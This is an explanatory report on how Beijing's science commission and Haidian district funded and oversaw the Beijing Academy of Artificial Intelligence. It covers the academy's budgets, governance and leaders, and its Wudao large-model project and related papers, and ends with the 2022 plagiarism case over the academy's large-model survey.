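# Beijing's municipal funding and oversight of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, from Wudao to open-source models

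## What is BAAI, and what part did the city play in founding it?

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), or Zhiyuan Institute (北京智源人工智能研究院), is a non-profit research institute in Beijing. It opened in November 2018 and drew attention abroad in 2021 with Wudao, a family of large models. Large models are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text, images or other data and can then be adapted to many tasks. BAAI has since turned towards models, software and datasets that anyone can download, and it hosts a large AI conference every year. Three years after the launch, the Beijing Municipal Government counted more than 260 people on BAAI's research team, including 94 part-time "BAAI scholars" and more than 160 full-time staff.

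The academy grew out of national policy. In 2017 China's central government issued its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan set broad goals and left ministries and local governments to work out the steps, according to DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), a profile from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. The city of Beijing responded in November 2018 with the Zhiyuan Action Plan, which centred on BAAI. No major public document came with the city's plan, so officials' statements are the best guide to its aims. Xu Qiang, who then directed the city's science commission, listed four tasks for it: building an open platform for algorithms, data and computing; setting up a high-level joint laboratory; finding and training elite researchers; and making Beijing a global hub through partnerships and AI summits.

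BAAI also shares targets with the city: it aims to rank among the world's top three AI research institutions within its first decade, and to help make Beijing one of the top three AI cities by 2028. *News & Updates* (2025), from Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab, summarises a 2025 interview in which Huang Tiejun, the academy's first head, argued for a publicly backed institute. He said BAAI's job is "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do", and that Beijing cannot expect recognition as an international science centre if it only repeats what others have done. Huang was looking back after more than six years and had an institute to promote, but his argument fits what Xu said at the start.

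### The launch

Officials unveiled the academy on 14 November 2018 at a technology-transfer convention. The guests included Wang Zhigang, the national minister of science and technology, and Chen Jining, Beijing's mayor, according to *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (Deng, 2018), an article from Peking University's news service.

Accounts of who founded BAAI differ. The Beijing Municipal Government credits the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission (the Commission) and Haidian, the north-western district that is home to Peking and Tsinghua universities. DigiChina credits the Ministry of Science and Technology and the municipal government. *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018), from the state news agency Xinhua, describes the ministry and the city as guiding the action plan. Most likely, the Commission and the district did the practical work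 and the ministry gave its approval.

The parties' contributions support that reading. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reported that in April 2019, five months after the launch, Zhang Guanglian, a deputy director of the Commission, said at a BAAI event that the Commission had provided 340 million yuan for 2018 and 2019 together, and that Haidian had helped with office space and its policies for attracting talent. Zhang added that the city would next seek the ministry's support to take on parts of a national AI research programme. Digital Watch's *Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence*, a directory entry, names both the ministry and the city as backers but does not specify what the ministry gave.

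Universities and companies joined from the start. Huanqiu lists Peking University, Tsinghua University, the search company Baidu, the phone maker Xiaomi, TikTok's owner ByteDance, the computer-vision company Megvii and the delivery company Meituan. DigiChina adds the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Neither source reports that any of these members contributed cash.

In April 2019 Megvii opened BAAI's first joint laboratory, and a deputy head of Haidian District helped unveil the plaque. The laboratory ran Objects365, a dataset for training software to find objects in pictures, which at first held more than 600,000 images with ten million labelled boxes. Huanqiu reported the dataset's publication but not its licence. BAAI also announced an unusual rule that results from a joint laboratory's funding would belong entirely to the institution that carried out the work, so a company could own the results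 of research that BAAI had paid for.

### The Commission and the "new-type" institution

The Commission is the city government's science department. It now works as one office with the administrative committee of Zhongguancun, a science park with 16 sub-parks across Beijing's districts. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission and Zhongguancun Science Park Administrative Committee* lists the Commission's duties under some twenty headings. The Commission proposes the city's research priorities, drafts its science regulations, evaluates the science sector and leads the system for supervising research project funds. It must also uphold the Communist Party's "centralized and unified leadership" over science and technology.

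The Commission oversees the "preparation, administration and services" of new-type research institutions (新型研发机构), which receive public money but have more freedom to run themselves than ordinary state institutes. BAAI is one of these institutions. The same document commits the Commission to less "micro-administration" and more autonomy for research bodies. These provisions do not name BAAI, and they describe today's merged office, so they are weak evidence of the powers the Commission held in 2018.

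Beijing set up two institutes of this type before BAAI, one for brain research and one for quantum information. Deng described all three as under the "direction and support" of the city and Haidian governments, which does not show how much was direction and how much was support. BAAI operates under trial measures that the city issued in 2018 to support "world-class" new-type institutions. Huang confirmed this in an October 2019 speech, covered in Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019).

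These institutes are managed more loosely, but the city still includes them in its plans. The Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission's draft AI plan for 2023 to 2025, *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）*, groups them with universities and leading technology companies as "strategic" research forces. The city intends to coordinate the layout of these forces.

### Legal form

On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, BAAI calls itself a "private non-profit organization". Directories list it more exactly as a private non-enterprise unit (民办非企业单位), a Chinese legal form for non-profit service providers that are neither companies nor state institutions. Such a body registers with the civil affairs authorities and ordinarily has a government department or an authorised organisation as its official supervisor.

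The directories' label for BAAI fits the academy's own English wording and is probably correct, but only BAAI's entry in the social-organisation registry would confirm its legal form and supervising body. The Beijing Municipal Government's account of the academy doesn't mention its legal form or supervising body.

The Commission is the obvious candidate for BAAI's supervisor, since it helped to launch the academy, paid for much of its early work and looks after new-type institutions in general. But another new-type institution, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, works under the Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, according to Beijing Normal University. Peking University's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the institute of that name as supported by both the city and the science ministry. Such support does not identify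 a legal supervisor, either for that institute or for BAAI.

The word "private" can mislead an English reader here, because it refers to how an organisation is registered and indicates little about where its money comes from or whom its managers listen to. At BAAI's 2019 conference Yin Yong, then a vice-mayor, called the academy a new-type institution that Beijing "strongly supports" and said he hoped it would become a major strategic platform for original research. Yin was mayor by the 2025 conference and again spoke at the opening (Beijing Municipal Government, *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks*, 2025).

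### The people in charge

BAAI has a council, led by a chairman (理事长), and a chief executive (院长) who ranks below the council. English-language sources translate 院长 as dean, president or director. Three people have held these two posts.

Zhang Hongjiang was chairman of the council by October 2019, when Huanqiu reported the chairman presiding over the opening of BAAI's first conference. Zhang is a computer scientist who had been a senior manager at Microsoft's Asian research laboratory and then chief executive of the software company Kingsoft. It is unclear when Zhang stopped being chairman. A speaker page for a Singapore AI conference, SCAI's *Hongjiang ZHANG* (2023), has the title "Chairman" of BAAI in its heading, but the biography lists Zhang as chairman of the academy's academic advisory committee, a different position.

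Huang Tiejun, then head of the computer science department at Peking University, ran the academy from the day it opened. By June 2024 Huang had become chairman, and Synced's *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024) shows that Wang Zhongyuan was president by then. An online directory entry, LabIndex's *Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远)*, dates Wang's appointment to February 2024. It is the only source for that month, though the date is consistent with the June report. Wang had previously worked in industry, at Microsoft Research Asia, Facebook, Meituan and the video company Kuaishou. Both were still in post in June 2026, according to a BAAI press release carried by Barchart (2026), and CGTN (2026) also quoted Wang as president that month.

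These are the careers of scientists and technology executives, and none of the published biographies includes a post at the Commission. This is only weak evidence against the idea that BAAI is a branch of the city bureaucracy, because the biographies do not identify who made the appointments, and a city can choose an outsider as easily as an official.

### Paying scientists: the first programme

BAAI's first large programme, the Zhiyuan Scholars Plan, funded scientists who mostly worked elsewhere. In April 2019 BAAI announced that it would support 100 outstanding AI scientists each year until 2021, giving each more than 500,000 yuan (about 74,800 US dollars) a year, according to Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019). The plan had four grades: chief scientists, research project managers, researchers and young scientists.

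One hundred scientists at 500,000 yuan each comes to at least 50 million yuan a year. The commitment may have been larger, because DigiChina understood the plan as 300 scholars over three years. If each year's group had kept its funding through the third year, the minimum for that year would have been 150 million yuan.

Recruitment was slower than that. Huang reported 69 scholars by the end of October 2019, against a target of 100 for the year. For 69 scholars, the minimum was 34.5 million yuan. In January 2020 DigiChina counted 65, including 47 established experts and 18 rising ones. Only four worked in the private sector. The programme had 94 part-time scholars in 2021, so it probably never came near 300 people at once, although some may have joined and left in between.

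Xinhua did not name who paid, but city money is the most plausible source. The Commission's 340 million yuan for 2018 and 2019 would have covered the first year's minimum several times over, and Zhang Guanglian announced that sum at the event where BAAI launched the programme. However, Zhang did not link the grant to the scholars in the remarks that Huanqiu reported, and BAAI could have used other income.

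Chinese research grants have traditionally come with itemised budgets, but BAAI offered a trial of lump-sum funding (包干制), in which scientists receive a total and decide how to spend it. Huang said the aim was to find the best people and give them money they could spend freely. BAAI also promised to let them choose their technical approach. According to DigiChina, Huang explained that scholars could pursue any project except those on a "negative list", which BAAI did not publish. Who drew up the list and whether the Commission had a say in it are not public, which makes the city's influence harder to judge.

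### The Beijing AI Principles

In May 2019, six months after the launch, BAAI's research centre for AI ethics and safety released the Beijing AI Principles, guidelines for developing, using and governing AI. Zeng Yi, a researcher with wide international contacts, led the centre. DigiChina ranked the principles among the first guidelines from a Chinese government-backed organisation to deal with privacy, freedom and rights in the use of AI. It also called them "still vague" and thought they were promising mainly for what they might lead to, since BAAI brought together universities, companies and officials and was well placed to turn them into working rules.

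The principles were not legally binding, and no account credits the city with writing them, but they served its purposes. At the conference that October, Huang presented them as a "Beijing solution" for guiding the healthy development of AI. At the same opening ceremony, Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, pointed instead to governance principles issued by a national expert committee that the ministry had set up.

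## How does the city fund and oversee BAAI, and how much of this is public?

The Commission publishes its duties towards institutes like BAAI and its own yearly totals, but how much BAAI receives is much harder to establish. The firmest figure is still the 340 million yuan that Zhang Guanglian announced for 2018 and 2019. Beijing's official newspaper has since described an extra grant for computing power without giving a sum. The Commission's totals only set upper limits on what it could have paid BAAI.

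### The Commission's formal powers

The Commission had the duty to set up, manage and serve new-type research institutions before its merger with the Zhongguancun committee. The same wording appears in its accounts for 2019, so it held this power within about a year of BAAI's launch. At that time it had twenty divisions, including one for managing research institutions and science finance and another for supervision and research integrity.

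In those accounts, and again in its accounts for 2020, the Commission (北京市科学技术委员会) states that it no longer reviews the creation or adjustment of research bodies and instead concentrates on planning and performance evaluation. That seems odd for a department whose duties include setting up institutes. The most likely explanation is that the Commission stopped approving research bodies in general but kept responsibility for those the city itself creates. The Commission left the sentence about reviews out of its 2026 budget, which could mean a change of policy or just a shorter text.

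The science ministry's 2019 national guidance on new-type R&D institutions, *关于促进新型研发机构发展的指导意见*, makes sponsors responsible for their institutions and requires whoever set one up to handle its closure. The sponsor, which can be the supervising department or the investor, must support the institution's operations and research and keep it from drifting into other fields. If the Commission is BAAI's sponsor, it has a duty to keep the academy going as well as a say over its closure. But BAAI's legal supervisor is unconfirmed, and Haidian District also helped launch the academy, so the Commission and the district may share these responsibilities.

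BAAI's terms depend more on the city's 2018 trial measures (北京市支持建设世界一流新型研发机构实施办法) than on the ministry's guidance. The ministry wrote that guidance later and for the whole country, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing decided about the academy's council, its spending rules or the ownership of its results and equipment.

### How free is BAAI to spend?

BAAI can set its own research tasks and decide how to spend its research money, according to Beijing Daily's *北京缘何成为AI创新之源？* (2026), an article about why so many open-source models come from the city. The newspaper belongs to Beijing's Communist Party committee and the article praises the city's foresight, so it is a sympathetic source. Still, its description is consistent with the lump-sum grants that BAAI offered its scholars in 2019.

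This freedom is unusual compared with the Commission's ordinary grants. *市财政局 市科委印发《北京市科技计划项目（课题）经费管理办法》* (2016), issued by Beijing's finance bureau and the Commission, sets the rules for those grants from January 2017. Under the rules, the Commission decides on the tasks and arranges for organisations registered in Beijing to carry them out. Each recipient may use the money only for its stated purpose.

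A programme for turning research into products at Huairou Science City, a research district north of central Beijing, shows how closely the Commission can manage such grants. In 2020 it collected 34 proposals and chose 22. It first checked whether each project was needed, whether the applicant was able and trustworthy enough to carry it out, and whether the application was genuine. Technical and financial experts then judged the plans and budgets, and the Commission ranked the proposals by score. An internal budget group and a meeting of the Commission's directors approved the programme. The Commission then applied to the finance bureau for the money, signed a task contract with each recipient and published the list online.

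BAAI could apply for this kind of funding, since any organisation registered in Beijing can take on a project. But if all its city funding had come from project grants, the Commission would have been setting its tasks one by one, which is hard to reconcile with Beijing Daily's account. More likely, BAAI has core funding on looser terms and may also receive ordinary project grants. The split between the two is not known, so it is hard to judge how much control the city has.

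Even with looser terms, BAAI has needed the city's approval for large new costs. Beijing Daily reports that city leaders approved additional special funding for BAAI to buy computing power for large models. The newspaper doesn't name the leaders or give the date or the sum, but it mentions the decision in its account of the project that BAAI started in October 2020. Huang Tiejun told the newspaper that the decision was precious because it let China act in time when large models arrived. BAAI's freedom to choose its research direction is limited when that direction needs more computing power than its existing budget can buy. In this case BAAI and the city wanted the same thing, so it doesn't show what would happen if they disagreed.

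### Who sits on the council?

Both of the council's known chairmen, Zhang Hongjiang and Huang Tiejun, are scientists. Zhang was still chairman in December 2021, according to *ZHANG Hongjiang joined AIR as Distinguished Visiting Professor* (AIR, Tsinghua University, 2021). He has also worked as an investor, and SCAI lists positions at the venture firm Source Code Capital and the investment company Carlyle.

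It is unclear whether any city or district officials sit on the academy's council, though they could do so even with an academic as chairman. A seat would give the city a say in the academy's plans without a formal instruction, and budget papers would not record how its representative used that seat.

### What the Commission's totals can prove

The Commission's 2026 budget is 10.34 billion yuan, 8.86% more than its initial budget for 2025. It attributes the increase partly to greater support for new-type research institutions. BAAI is not one of the 19 units whose budgets make up the total, and the budget's explanatory text does not mention the academy. The Commission also plans no subsidies for affiliated units. Any money for BAAI in this budget is therefore almost certainly part of project spending, which accounts for 10 billion yuan of the total.

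BAAI's funding can't be calculated from the reference to new-type institutions. The whole budget grew by about 842 million yuan, and the Commission gives several other reasons for the growth, including more money for the city's natural science foundation, new projects for commercialising research and higher staff costs. Some programmes may also have shrunk, so the extra support for institutes could be larger than the growth left after subtracting these other increases.

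BAAI would also have to share that support. Beijing Youth Daily's *北京何以打造“人工智能第一城”* (2026) counts four new-type institutions in AI alone. *活力中国调研行｜北京全力打造全球人工智能创新高地* (2026), from the Beijing media outlet 前线融媒, mentions BAAI, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, the Zhongguancun Academy's partner institute (opened in 2024) and an institute for AI in science (opened in 2021). Beijing also has such institutes outside AI.

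If the 2026 budget lists a sum for BAAI, it is most likely in the tables that accompany the text. One table lists performance targets for individual projects, and others cover procurement and the services the Commission buys.

The accounts for earlier years show actual spending, and the Commission breaks its science spending down by purpose:

| Purpose | 2019 (million yuan) | 2020 (million yuan) |
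|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 1,785 | 1,963 |
| Applied research | 973 | 1,421 |
| Technology research and development | 1,161 | 627 |
| Research facilities and services | 376 | 369 |
| Administration | 240 | 291 |
| Other science spending | 98 | 365 |
| Smaller items | 54 | 70 |

The Commission spent 1.96 billion yuan on basic research in 2020, so BAAI can't have received more than that from the Commission under that heading. The actual amount must have been well below it, because the same heading also covered new materials, life sciences, vehicle technology and a mathematics institute at Yanqi Lake.

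But BAAI's money could have come under another heading. In 2020 the Commission helped the city's brain research institute, another new-type institution, to buy a second office building, and entered the purchase under "other science spending". The Commission also moved programmes between headings, listing the Huairou programme under basic research in 2019 and under technology research and development in 2020. Spending under a single heading is therefore a less reliable upper limit on BAAI's funding than it looks. The safer limit for 2020 is the Commission's total project spending of 4.99 billion yuan, but that is too high to narrow down BAAI's funding much.

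The accounts mention the brain and mathematics institutes by name, but not BAAI. BAAI may still have received money, because the Commission names those two institutes only as examples when explaining why spending differed from the initial budget. A grant to BAAI that was in the budget from the start would have needed no explanation.

In 2020 the Commission spent 5.11 billion yuan on science, 41% more than its initial budget of 3.61 billion. In 2019 it spent 17% more than initially budgeted. An initial budget is therefore a poor guide to what an institute will receive that year, especially if officials approve extra money during the year, as they did at some point for BAAI's computing.

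The Commission's spending of 5.26 billion yuan in 2020 and its budget of 10.34 billion for 2026 don't show that the city has doubled its support for science, because they aren't directly comparable. The 2020 figure is what the Commission and its units alone spent, while the 2026 figure is a plan that also includes the Zhongguancun committee.

The Commission spent about 4.93 billion yuan in 2018 and 4.79 billion in 2019. If the whole 340 million yuan grant went through its accounts in those two years, BAAI received about 3.5% of that spending, which is a large share for one new institute but a small part of the city's science budget.

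### Haidian's money and the investment funds

Haidian District could have paid BAAI separately, and the Commission's accounts would not show it. In May 2019 the district offered up to 200 million yuan to institutions and teams that make major breakthroughs in AI, deciding each case separately. Haidian District People's Government's *Fifteen Measures for Accelerating the Innovation-driven Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists new-type institutions among those the district intended to support, so BAAI was probably eligible. The district also offered to cover up to 30% of the cost of AI exchange events, with a maximum of 5 million yuan. These maximums applied to any successful applicant and are not evidence that the district paid BAAI.

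The same measures name BAAI as the district's partner in launching a planned 2 billion yuan fund to help AI scientists start companies. BAAI would help invest this money, not receive it for its own research. The measures do not give the amount either partner would contribute.

Beijing's municipal AI fund had approved 6.46 billion yuan for 64 investments by the end of April 2026, according to a 前线融媒 article that praises BAAI but does not list it among the recipients. Investment funds normally buy stakes in companies, and BAAI, as a non-profit, has no shares to sell. Companies that grew out of its work are therefore more plausible recipients than BAAI itself.

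Even a complete list of grants would understate the city's support for BAAI, because some of it isn't money. BAAI was to receive government data as well as funding, according to DigiChina, and Haidian helped with its offices.

### Could BAAI's budget be 3 to 5 billion yuan a year?

LabIndex's online directory entry *BAAI* puts the academy's annual budget at 3 to 5 billion yuan (about 420 to 700 million US dollars) but cites no source for the figure. This is the only estimate of the academy's total budget among these accounts, and it is probably much too high.

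If the Commission were paying the full 3 to 5 billion yuan, BAAI would take between 29% and 48% of the Commission's 2026 budget. The Commission would have to fund all its other work from the rest, including the natural science foundation, drug development and the other new-type institutions. The estimate looks even less likely against the Commission's 2020 spending, of which 3 billion yuan would have been 57% and 5 billion 95%.

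The estimate is also far larger than the only grant whose size is known. That grant, 340 million yuan for 2018 and 2019, averages 170 million a year, so BAAI's income would have had to grow about 18-fold to reach 3 billion. BAAI's costs have surely risen, since computing for large models is expensive, but a directory entry is not enough evidence for growth on that scale.

None of this disproves the estimate, because BAAI could also have income from Haidian, the national government, companies or its services. The entry mentions BAAI's access to a national AI investment fund worth 8.2 billion dollars. Its compiler may have included in the yearly budget money that BAAI might help to invest or might later apply for. BAAI's accounts would show whether the estimate is correct.

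### How the Commission evaluates what it pays for

The Commission says it relies on evaluation, so its published evaluations should give the best view of its oversight. For 2020 it scored 117 projects, just over half of the total, which together involved 3.62 billion yuan. The responsible units assessed 116 of these themselves. They gave 95 projects at least 90 points out of 100, and no project scored below 60.

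The remaining project was the Huairou programme, the only one for which the Commission published a full report that year. The Commission hired an outside firm, which read documents and made telephone enquiries, and the programme scored 88.36. The evaluators found that some targets were vague and that four of the 22 contracts were late. They also criticised the Commission for paying the whole grant at once for work that would take two or three years. The recipients had spent only 15.1% of the city's money by the end of the year.

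The Commission counted the Huairou money as fully paid when the recipients had not yet spent most of it. If future accounts list a grant to BAAI in one year, the money could likewise pay for research over the following two or three years, so the figure would not show what the academy spent that year.

The pattern was similar for 2019. The Commission scored 71 of its 172 projects, 70 of them by a simplified procedure, and published one full report, on restoring the Yongding River. City funding for that project was 20 million yuan, about 0.5 per cent of the 3.79 billion yuan under evaluation.

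The simpler assessments can still contain useful detail. The Commission's 2019 accounts include the assessment form for the city's natural science foundation, which planned to spend 266 million yuan and spent nearly all of it. The form allotted 10 points for spending the budget, 40 for completing the planned work and 50 for results and user satisfaction. The foundation reported 968 patent applications against a target of at least 500, and 904 papers in good journals against a target of 800. The office that ran the foundation gave it a total score of 96.7. The patent target can't have been demanding, since the foundation beat it so easily.

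A form like this for BAAI would show the size of a grant, the results the Commission expected and the results it got. The obvious place to look for one is the separate attachment to the accounts that contains the self-assessments for 2020. A high score would not replace an audit of the academy's books to check whether it had spent the money as it reported.

The city has published some of BAAI's results outside this system. The Beijing Municipal Government credits the academy with helping to publish more than 1,470 papers in its first three years, along with 78 applications for Chinese patents, 44 patent grants and 24 software registrations. The foundation's form covers the same kinds of output. But the city gives no targets or costs, so readers can't tell from these figures whether the Commission thought it was getting good value.

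## What did the Wudao project build, and was it the city's project?

Wudao (悟道) was a family of AI models that researchers from BAAI, universities and companies built together from late 2020. BAAI led the work and announced the results. The city funded the academy and later presented Wudao as a local success, but no known source shows that the Commission chose the project or set its aims. The best-known model, with 1.75 trillion parameters, has the least public documentation.

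### Who built it

Tang Jie, a computer science professor at Tsinghua, led Wudao while serving as BAAI's vice president for academic research. More than 100 scientists from Peking University, Tsinghua, Renmin University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and elsewhere contributed, according to Synced's *China's GPT-3?* (2021).

Many of the Wudao researchers belonged to both a university and BAAI. *CPM-2* (Zhang, Gu et al., 2021), one of the project's main papers, lists its authors' affiliations as Tsinghua's computer science department and BAAI. These shared affiliations, like BAAI's use of part-time scholars, make it hard to separate Tsinghua's research from BAAI's. Tsinghua promotes Wudao as the work of its own professor.

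Companies joined mainly to find uses for the models. In March 2021 BAAI was discussing applications with the search company Sogou, the security firm 360, Alibaba, the start-up Zhipu.AI and the Xinhua news agency. By the second launch it had 22 partner companies, including Xiaomi and Kuaishou, according to *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023). Alibaba researchers also co-wrote the paper on Wudao's image generator.

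### The first models

BAAI announced Wudao 1.0 in March 2021. It consisted of four separate models:

- Wen Yuan, with 2.6 billion parameters, processed Chinese and English text.
- Wen Lan, with 1 billion, linked pictures to text and had learned from 50 million picture-text pairs.
- Wen Hui, with 11.3 billion, wrote poetry and answered questions.
- Wen Su worked on proteins and genes.

Some of this research predated the launch. Wen Yuan was based on CPM, a Chinese language model that Tsinghua and BAAI released in December 2020 after training it for two weeks on 64 Nvidia chips, according to *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023). *CPM* (2020) already described plans for a larger model with more data and more languages, and warned that training was extremely expensive.

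Wen Hui used a new training method called GLM. At the time, models such as Google's BERT read the words on both sides of a gap but were poor at writing long passages. Models such as OpenAI's GPT wrote well but could use only the words that came before. Du, Qian and colleagues (2021) combined the two approaches in *GLM*. They removed random stretches of text until at least 15% of it was missing, shuffled the order of the gaps and trained the model to fill each one word by word, using the text on both sides. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, their model averaged 77.0, compared with 72.0 for a BERT model of the same size trained on the same data.

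The models in that paper had between 110 million and 515 million parameters, so the results support the method but don't cover the 11.3-billion-parameter version that BAAI announced.

### Wudao 2.0

BAAI unveiled Wudao 2.0 at its annual conference on Tuesday 1 June 2021, according to Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021). Feng puts the launch on the Monday in the South China Morning Post article *US-China tech war*. Some online accounts wrongly give the year as 2022, but newspapers were covering the launch in June 2021.

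BAAI reported that Wudao had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times the 175 billion of OpenAI's GPT-3 and 150 billion more than Google's Switch Transformer. It said the model was trained on 4.9 terabytes of images and text and achieved top results on nine benchmarks. BAAI also introduced Hua Zhibing, a "virtual student" that could write poems and draw.

Ding and Xiao found that Wudao 2.0 was a series of models, including CPM-2 for language, a new version of Wen Lan, the image generator CogView, and M6, a joint project of Alibaba and Tsinghua. Much of the press described it as one model that could do everything, which Ding and Xiao call overhyped. They also found no paper that clearly describes the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, so outsiders can't properly assess it.

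Wudao's individual models are easier to judge than the project as a whole. One of them, CPM-2, came in a standard version with 11 billion parameters and an expanded version with 198 billion. The 11-billion version solved 69.4% of a set of primary-school maths problems, compared with 61.6% for mT5-XXL, a Google model of similar size. mT5-XXL was very slightly ahead on reading comprehension. CPM-2 was trained on 2.3 terabytes of Chinese text and 300 gigabytes of English, so the 4.9 terabytes in the launch reports refers to another collection or to several combined.

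CogView turned written descriptions into pictures. In *CogView*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2021) describe how they first trained a program to convert each picture into a grid of 1,024 codes from a list of 8,192, much as a sentence is a string of words from a dictionary. They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 30 million pictures with Chinese captions, so that it could predict a picture's codes from its caption. Training ran on 512 Nvidia chips. An ordinary model of this size broke down within 1,000 steps, so the team found ways to keep the numbers inside the network from growing too large. On blurred images, CogView scored better than OpenAI's DALL-E on a standard measure of image quality.

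### Why ten times the parameters didn't mean ten times the computation

Wudao 2.0 reached its size with a mixture of experts, a design that splits part of a model into many sub-networks, or "experts". *FastMoE* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) explains that a small network called the gate scores every expert for each piece of input. Only the one or two experts with the highest scores process that input, and the model combines their outputs, giving more weight to higher scores.

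An ordinary model with 100 million parameters uses all of them on every word. A mixture of experts with 50 million shared parameters and 19 experts of 50 million each has 1 billion parameters, ten times as many. But if the gate picks one expert per word, the model uses only the shared parameters and that expert's 50 million, which is still 100 million per word, plus a little for the gate.

The larger model doesn't learn ten times as much either. If the gate spreads the words evenly, each expert is trained on only about one word in 19. Zhang and colleagues made the 198-billion-parameter version of CPM-2 by copying the smaller model several times, so at first the extra parameters held nothing new.

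A model's parameter count is a poor guide to how much computation its training took. Ding and Xiao's figures imply that Alibaba's M6-T, a mixture of experts with 1 trillion parameters, took about a fifth as much computation to train as CogView, a model from the same week in 2021 with 4 billion parameters. CogView took about a twelfth as much as GPT-3.

Extra experts can still help. He and colleagues trained two models for 70 hours on eight chips, one of which had 96 experts in each layer and used two at a time. Both models did almost the same amount of calculation per word. The mixture of experts trained about three times more slowly because the chips had to exchange so much data, but it predicted text better by the end. BAAI's claim that FastMoE made training 47 times faster doesn't contradict this result, because it compares FastMoE with a basic way of running the same kind of network.

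FastMoE's main contribution was to let people train such models on ordinary graphics chips with PyTorch, a widely used programming framework. Google's system depended on Google's own chips and software. But the published FastMoE tests used at most eight chips, far fewer than a trillion-parameter model needs. In January 2022, *DeepSpeed-MoE*, a paper on a competing system, reported finding no large-scale FastMoE results.

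### What the researchers published

| Part of Wudao | Results in the paper | Files published |
|---|---|---|
| FastMoE | Tests on up to 8 chips | Code, under the Apache 2 licence |
| GLM (method behind Wen Hui) | Models with 110 to 515 million parameters | Code and weights |
| CPM-2 (second version of Wen Yuan) | Models with 11 and 198 billion parameters | Code and weights |
| CogView | A model with 4 billion parameters | Code and weights |

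The release notices in the GLM, CPM-2 and CogView papers link to the files but don't mention a licence. A later journal paper, *Towards artificial general intelligence via a multimodal foundation model*, describes training the new Wen Lan on 650 million picture-text pairs.

These papers show that Wudao produced research that others could check and reuse. They don't verify the claims about the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, including those about the nine benchmarks.

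### What did the city contribute?

The city's clearest contribution was general funding for BAAI. The city is unlikely to have awarded the 340 million yuan for 2018 and 2019 with Wudao in mind, because the project started only in October 2020, though BAAI may have had some of the grant left by then. VentureBeat's *China’s massive multimodal model highlights AI research gap* mentions the grant while covering Wudao, which could suggest that the money was for the model.

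The city's special funding for computing power is the closest thing to a Wudao grant. Its date is unknown, so it could have paid for the 2021 models, later ones or both. No known computing contract connects the city directly to Wudao.

Other evidence suggests that the computing came from BAAI and national facilities. Ding and Xiao list BAAI as the source of CPM-2's computing. Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, a report for the news site PingWest, says the team gained access to supercomputers with help from members who had worked on national supercomputing projects. BaGuaLu, an even larger model that BAAI helped build in 2022, ran on a national supercomputer in the eastern city of Wuxi. The GLM paper lists the national science foundation and BAAI as funders. The city could have supported any of this work by funding BAAI, but there is no sign that it picked the project.

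Public support also had limits. The Tsinghua team first tried to train GLM-130B, an open model with 130 billion parameters, in January 2022. When planning it, the team found no organisation willing to sponsor such a large project and give the result away, according to Tsinghua KEG's *GLM-130B*, though BAAI eventually took part. If the city had been driving the Wudao research, the team would probably have found a sponsor for this next step more easily.

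The stated reasons for building large models came from the academy. At the 2021 conference Zhang Hongjiang, then BAAI's chairman, said that the way to artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle almost any intellectual task) was "big models and big computer". The PingWest report also names four members of BAAI's board: Zhu Songchun of Peking University and senior technologists from Baidu, Megvii and Xiaomi. None of the four was a city official, but the list is incomplete.

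In November 2021, after Wudao's results were out, the Beijing Municipal Government republished a Beijing Daily article that called Wudao China's first homegrown model with trillion-scale parameters and treated it as a sign that the time was right to promote the city's plans for AI. The article credits BAAI with the work and doesn't mention the city choosing the project. If the city had chosen it, it would have had good reason to include that, so the omission is mild evidence that it hadn't.

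Wudao is therefore best described as BAAI's project, with the city as a funder. The city could probably have slowed the project by refusing to fund computing, but there is no evidence that it told the researchers what to build.

### The plagiarism case

BAAI led *A Roadmap for Big Model*, a survey of research on large models posted in March 2022. The survey had about 100 authors, ran to some 200 pages and covered 16 topics, from training data to protein research.

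On 8 April Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google Brain, showed that the survey contained passages copied from at least a dozen other papers. Carlini (2022), in *A Case of Plagarism in Machine Learning Research*, explains that a co-author reading the survey had recognised sentences from their own joint paper on finding duplicate text in training data. Carlini then used the software from that paper to compare the survey with papers from leading conferences. To rule out stock phrases, he kept only runs of at least ten words that appeared in exactly one earlier paper. The search could have missed some copying because it didn't cover papers that conferences hadn't accepted.

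Four days later Carlini asked readers not to start a witch hunt. Carlini wrote that about 1% of accepted papers contained a higher share of copied text, and that outsiders didn't know what had happened among so many authors. According to Ding and Xiao, journalists suspected that senior researchers had delegated sections to graduate students and given them as little as a week to write them. Ding and Xiao see the case as a sign that BAAI might struggle to coordinate large groups and check the quality of their work.

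BAAI apologised to the Google researcher, according to CNA, an American research organisation. Sha Yuan, who had submitted the survey, withdrew it on 20 April. Carlini's check is the only investigation these accounts describe, and none mentions any action by the city. It is unknown whether the Commission's research integrity staff looked into the case.

### From Wudao to start-ups

Several Wudao researchers went on to lead some of China's most prominent AI start-ups, according to Jiang's *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools* (2024). For example, Liu Zhiyuan, a senior author of CPM-2, co-founded ModelBest, which started in August 2022, a little over a year after Wudao 2.0 (Yicai Global, *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code*). ModelBest's MiniCPM models continue the CPM name, and the company raised hundreds of millions of yuan in April 2024.

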